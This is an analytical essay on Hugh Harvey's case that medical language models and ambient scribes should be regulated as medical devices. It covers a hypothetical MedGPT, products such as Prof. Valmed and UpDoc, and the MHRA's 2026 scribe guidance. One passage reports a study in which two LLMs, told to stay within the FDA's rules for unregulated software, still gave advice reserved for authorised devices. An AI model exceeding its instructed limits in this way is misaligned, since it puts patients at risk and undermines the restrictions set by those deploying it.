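The case against strict regulation is that delay also harms people. Patients go without a useful product while its maker waits for an audit, and a small company may run out of money before the audit is done. Delays affect software more than most devices, because developers like to change it every few weeks and a significant change can mean another review. Unclear rules also put buyers off. Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025) reported that regulatory uncertainty had held back software that drafts clinical notes, despite promising early tests.

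Some experts want separate rules for some clinical AI. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that AI built and used inside academic hospitals should have some oversight but not be regulated like a commercial device, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

Harvey accepts that over-regulation makes new products "very, very slow" to arrive, but he replies that the rules save lives and that the queues come from too few reviewers rather than bad rules. He also tells founders that a certificate is a "moat", because a company that has one can sell and its uncertified rivals can't. His point about reviewers is good, but hiring more of them wouldn't make the evidence any cheaper to collect. The moat is a strange argument to offer critics, because a barrier that protects a certified company can also keep out a better product.

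His safety argument is stronger, though he got the thalidomide story behind it wrong. He said the FDA began with the scandal, when it traces its origins to 1906, and he called the sedative a drug for high blood pressure. The FDA never approved thalidomide during the scandal because its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data, so the United States escaped most of the harm seen in Europe. This history supports Harvey's argument better than his own version does, since it shows an existing regulator preventing harm. For devices, the closer American example is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that injured thousands of women and helped push Congress to pass the device law of 1976.

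Harvey has a financial stake in regulation because Hardian earns its money by helping companies comply with it. Complicated rules and a broad definition of a medical device both bring in business. But some of the changes he asks for would reduce that business. He wants regulators to publish their advice, which would make his private knowledge of it less valuable, and he wants companies to be able to run one study and get one certificate that is accepted worldwide.

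## Why does Harvey argue that language models used in medicine are medical devices?

Harvey argues that a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device, so a company that offers a language model to help with diagnosis or treatment is selling one, however new the technology is. Regulators broadly agree. Harvey also applies the argument to ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, but the MHRA has disagreed with him on those.

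Harvey made the basic case in "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices" (TU Dresden, 2023), a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2023 and written with Stephen Gilbert of TU Dresden, Tom Melvin, Erik Vollebregt and Paul Wicks. In a summary for DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, the five wrote that LLMs become devices when they "enter the realm of medical decision making". Gilbert, the lead author, called chatbots unsafe for medical advice in a statement carried by MEDICA, a trade fair, because nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of their clinical information. The five did not want a ban, but advised developers to choose a specific purpose, do the work required for its risk class, restrict what users can ask and what the model can answer, and manage quality throughout.

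The paper's title goes further than the law. An earlier MHRA blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (March 2023), says that an LLM is likely to be a medical device if its developer adapts or promotes it for medical purposes, but that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims. This leaves a gap, because people increasingly use general chatbots for health decisions even though the makers say they shouldn't, as the review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out.

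The MHRA's post also contradicts Harvey's complaint on Global Perspectives on Digital Health that regulators took about two years to make any public statement on whether LLMs were devices. The MHRA published the post about three months after ChatGPT's release. Harvey may have been thinking of software that summarises, which the post doesn't mention.

### MedGPT, an imaginary product

Also in 2023, Harvey and his colleague Mike Pogose wrote Hardian Health's *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device*, which works through the approval of a hypothetical product called MedGPT. It would give a doctor the three most likely diagnoses for a patient. They limited its intended purpose to use by qualified doctors in outpatient consultations with adults whose condition was not immediately life-threatening. They excluded emergencies, pregnancy and psychiatry, and said that doctors should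 not rely on it for a formal diagnosis.

They thought MedGPT would probably be class IIa in the UK and EU, since it would inform a doctor's decision rather than make it. It could move up to class IIb or III if the maker claimed that it diagnosed or treated patients. A notified body might not accept such a fine distinction for a product whose whole output is a list of diagnoses.

In their design, software would add facts from a medical knowledge base to the doctor's question and send both to another company's language model. The software would check the model's answer against the knowledge base and return it for correction if the facts didn't match. Fixed rules would block questions outside the intended purpose.

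Harvey and Pogose saw three major hurdles, one of which was the knowledge base. Papers can be biased or out of date, and guidelines and disease rates differ between countries, so somebody would have to select and check its contents for each place where doctors used the product.

The language model was a bigger problem because it was "software of unknown provenance", the engineers' term for a component without proper records of how it was built and tested. OpenAI kept those details secret and could change or withdraw the model at any time. Harvey and Pogose concluded that no product with an LLM at its core would get approval until somebody produced a properly documented model. The MHRA had been less pessimistic, writing only that compliance "may prove troublesome". The main standard for medical software, IEC 62304, does allow components of unknown provenance if the maker specifies what they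 have to do and controls the risk of their failing.

Clinical proof was probably the largest hurdle, requiring what Harvey and Pogose called "the mother of clinical investigations". The maker would have to show that MedGPT was no worse than doctors at listing likely diagnoses for nearly any problem an adult might bring to an outpatient clinic. Experts would have to agree on acceptable answers for a huge number of cases, and ideally the company wouldn't change the system until the study ended. A claim that MedGPT saved doctors time would need another study.

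Even after approval, the maker would have to keep auditing the model's answers, potentially billions of them, and couldn't update the model freely. Regulators were then working on change control plans, which let a maker get permission in advance for a defined set of updates. The FDA has since finalised its guidance on them.

Harvey and Pogose predicted that a product like MedGPT would take "millions in capital and several years". For comparison, they wrote that deep learning took off around 2012 and the first approved AI device followed about five years later. They said this device was Kheiron's breast-screening software, which Harvey had worked on, and that it had a class IIa CE mark. If the class is right, a notified body must have reviewed the software, which was unclear from the 2018 news reports. The claim that it was first is doubtful, since Arterys had its American clearance earlier.

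### The products that came next

About two years later, a real product called Prof. Valmed arrived that looked a lot like MedGPT. It answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment by searching a database of validated medical sources, and gives references. According to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a notified body certified it for the EU in class IIb. VDE, a German technology association, helped the company through certification, so it has an interest in the product's success. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* also reported that it was the first medical language AI in that class. In *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, Harvey (2025) claimed more broadly that no LLM had been cleared as a device anywhere before.

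The MedGPT article was right about the general design but less accurate about the obstacles. According to Fraser's *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), Prof. Valmed uses ChatGPT 4.0, so its makers apparently did not have to wait for a fully documented model. VDE didn't explain how the makers dealt with the missing records. It described rigorous software testing, but no clinical study on the scale that Harvey and Pogose had expected. The product's class was higher than the one they gave MedGPT, perhaps because the product also helps doctors choose treatments.

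Certification doesn't show that Prof. Valmed is better than an ordinary chatbot. Fraser cites a study in which Prof. Valmed did no better than a general LLM at suggesting rare rheumatological diagnoses. Rare diseases are a hard test, though, and doctors may still value answers with checked references.

The US FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. Its maker describes it as the first medical device software with an LLM that talks to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The model plays a small role, asking patients about their blood glucose, meals and symptoms. Separate software then carries out insulin instructions set by a physician, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device*. UpDoc went through the quick 510(k) route, although Harvey and Pogose had thought a new kind of product like MedGPT might need the slower De Novo review.

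Harvey also predicted on the podcast that the first approved LLMs would seem disappointingly limited and that their scope would grow as makers learned how to prove safety. UpDoc fits this prediction very well, but Prof. Valmed fits it less well because it covers both diagnosis and treatment.

### Does Harvey underrate the models?

Harvey said on the podcast that his most controversial opinion was that LLMs are "massively, massively overrated" for reasoning. He thinks they are excellent at finding text by its meaning and at connecting concepts. He could see them helping with triage, preliminary diagnosis and treatment planning if they had tight limits, good studies and monitoring after sale.

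In Hardian Health's *High hopes and hard truths about AI in healthcare*, Harvey supported his doubts by citing a test of five models on more than 2,000 cancer questions. Only GPT-4 scored above the 50th percentile of human oncologists, and it still made clinically significant errors. He also cited a study in which AI-drafted replies to patients increased the time staff spent reading messages.

Later results are more favourable, even in the review by Fraser, a critic of the technology. In one trial, 92 physicians worked through five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 43% and those without it 37%, and the model alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. In another study, general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease. They made errors in 13% of cases with a medical LLM's help and 24% without it, though in 6.5% of cases the model produced a hallucination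 likely to matter clinically. A third study tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice and found potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases. Ten human doctors gave safer but less complete answers than the average model.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors reason far better, so Harvey's general claim has aged badly. His stronger point is that it is hard to confine a general model to one medical task and measure the results. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) prompted two LLMs to stay within the FDA's rules for unregulated software, but both readily gave the kind of advice that only an authorised device should give.

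### The case against unregulated scribes

Scribes are a harder case because their makers can say they only do paperwork. Harvey and Pogose rejected this argument in Hardian Health's *Are LLM-based ambient scribes and clinical summarisers medical devices?*, which also covers software that drafts discharge summaries and summarises radiology reports.

Harvey and Pogose started from the purpose of the documents. A clinical note or discharge summary tells the next clinician what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it, so a mistake can delay treatment or lead to the wrong one. The documents therefore matter to patients' safety, but whether the software is a medical device legally depends on whether it is meant for diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or a similar purpose. Passing on a record of someone else's diagnosis isn't obviously any of these, and the European guidance they quoted excludes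 software that only stores or communicates data.

Harvey and Pogose also argued that writing clinical documents is part of a regulated profession, so software that does it should be regulated too. This is the weakest step in their argument, because professional rules decide who may practise medicine, while whether a product is a device depends on what it is for. A word processor doesn't become a medical device because the doctor using it has to be registered. They wrote that only accredited professionals may produce these documents, but they also mentioned the qualifications of NHS medical secretaries, who are not registered clinicians.

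Their argument about summarising is better. A summary keeps some facts and drops others, and nobody can reconstruct the consultation from it. They compared this to lossy compression, in which a computer shrinks a file by permanently discarding information. Under the European guidance, lossless compression is exempt, but software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device. They also cited a European ruling that software for filtering and delaying alarms from bedside monitors counts as a device, even though another machine generates the alarms.

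However, the guidance says "may", and the alteration has to serve a medical purpose. The alarm software affected the live monitoring of a patient, which is a medical purpose by definition. A scribe that shortens a conversation is less directly connected to a medical purpose.

Harvey and Pogose then argued that clinicians won't check everything, because the software would save little time if they had to compare each summary with the full recording or record. They quoted the MHRA's general software guidance, which said that a program may be a device if it interprets data and the professional does not review the raw data. I would distinguish, as they didn't, between a doctor who has just seen the patient and can check a scribe's note from memory, and a doctor signing a discharge summary who may never have read the whole record behind it.

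For the United States, they used the FDA's four conditions for exempting decision-support software from device rules. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, must support or give recommendations to a professional, and must let the professional review the basis for those recommendations. Harvey and Pogose found that summarisers met only the second condition and concluded that they "must be considered as medical devices".

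That doesn't follow, because software that fails the four conditions loses only one exemption. It is a device only if it also meets the legal definition of one, and American law has separate exemptions for administrative software and for some electronic patient records. By Harvey and Pogose's account, summarisers fail the third condition because they make no recommendations, which doesn't suggest greater risk. They also counted a scribe as analysing images because a doctor might mention a scan during the consultation, which is a very broad reading of the first condition. The conditions come from a 2016 law, and the FDA revised its guidance on them in January 2026, after the article was published.

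Harvey and Pogose also said that the FDA had confirmed their reading of the conditions in replies to formal requests about how it would classify such products. Those replies are private, so outsiders can't check what the agency was asked or whether it classified the products as devices.

### Britain changes course

At first, British guidance moved towards Harvey's position. In early 2025, MHRA guidance on digital mental health products gave AI summaries of consultations as an example of "high" functionality. NHS England then published guidance on scribes on 27 April, according to the NHS's *Latest news*. The trade site PharmiWeb interpreted it as requiring any scribe that summarises to be classed as a device. The law firm Burges Salmon was more careful in *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance*, telling buyers to ensure that a product was registered and certified if it qualified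 as a device.

Few companies seem to have complied. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on offer to British clinicians in November 2025. Companies openly described only nine as class I devices, and the paper found only six of those on the MHRA's register. Buyers would have learned little about a class I product even from its registration.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA settled the matter differently. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) sets out nine examples, which come down to these:

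| What the product does | Medical device? |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Sorts information into lists, such as current medicines, for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, partly from the patient's record, for review | No |
| Adds "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
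| Only summarises, but its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Analyses test results and suggests diagnoses for a report | Yes |
| Decides on follow-up tests and orders them without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The MHRA's main reason is that software can be useful in medicine without having a medical purpose. A program that reproduces a medical textbook may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but it isn't meant to diagnose anything. The agency also says that a product's technology doesn't determine its purpose, so a scribe isn't a device just because it contains an LLM. Hallucinations don't give a product a new purpose either, though the maker should design the product to limit them.

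Scribes that count as devices are class IIa if they provide decisive information for a diagnosis, and usually class I otherwise. The law did not change, as the unofficial guide MedDeviceGuide notes, but the MHRA updated its mental health guidance on the same day. This removed some of the basis for Harvey's argument about Britain.

The MHRA has a good answer to the claim that clinical documents have a medical purpose in themselves, but it deals less well with omissions. Its test for a summary is whether the software is meant to provide anything "beyond what was discussed", which doesn't catch a scribe that leaves out a drug allergy. The agency relies on the clinician to notice, although Harvey and Pogose had quoted its own earlier warning that professionals may not have time to verify every summary. The MHRA's reading of the present law is still more convincing than Harvey's, and his argument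 works better as a reason to change the law.

A web and news search found no response from Harvey to the new guidance. He often comments on regulation on LinkedIn, so he may have replied there.

### Doctors object

Other doctors did respond, some with arguments much like Harvey's. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*, the Royal College of Physicians called scribes "inference machines" because they judge what is important enough to keep. It warned that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them, and that clinicians and hospitals would take more of the blame for errors. Anne Kinderlerer, its digital health lead, thinks weak rules now could lead to a loss of confidence and much tighter rules later. The complaint about marketing applies to device law in general, which always starts from a product's intended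 purpose.

BMJ's *AI scribes* reported similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who said the decision relies on doctors to judge products they are not trained to assess. NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users remain responsible for checking whatever a scribe produces. They also told hospitals to train staff, monitor risks and review any new feature that might turn a scribe into a medical device.

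Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). It's hard to say whether scribes make records worse without an error rate and a comparison with notes that doctors write themselves. Harvey and Pogose had asked makers to measure this, but under the new guidance, device law doesn't require makers of simple scribes to do so.

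The industry was happier. The trade body techUK welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe maker Heidi, argued in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Heidi benefits from lighter rules, and Hardian would gain work from stricter ones.

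Yesil's *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (2026) reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. None of the suppliers had registered, and they relied on disclaimers instead. In Europe, a notified body certified Tandem Health's tool for assisting with clinical coding, according to the company's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*. In Britain, clinical coding software can fall outside device law if it only matches codes to what people said. In October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
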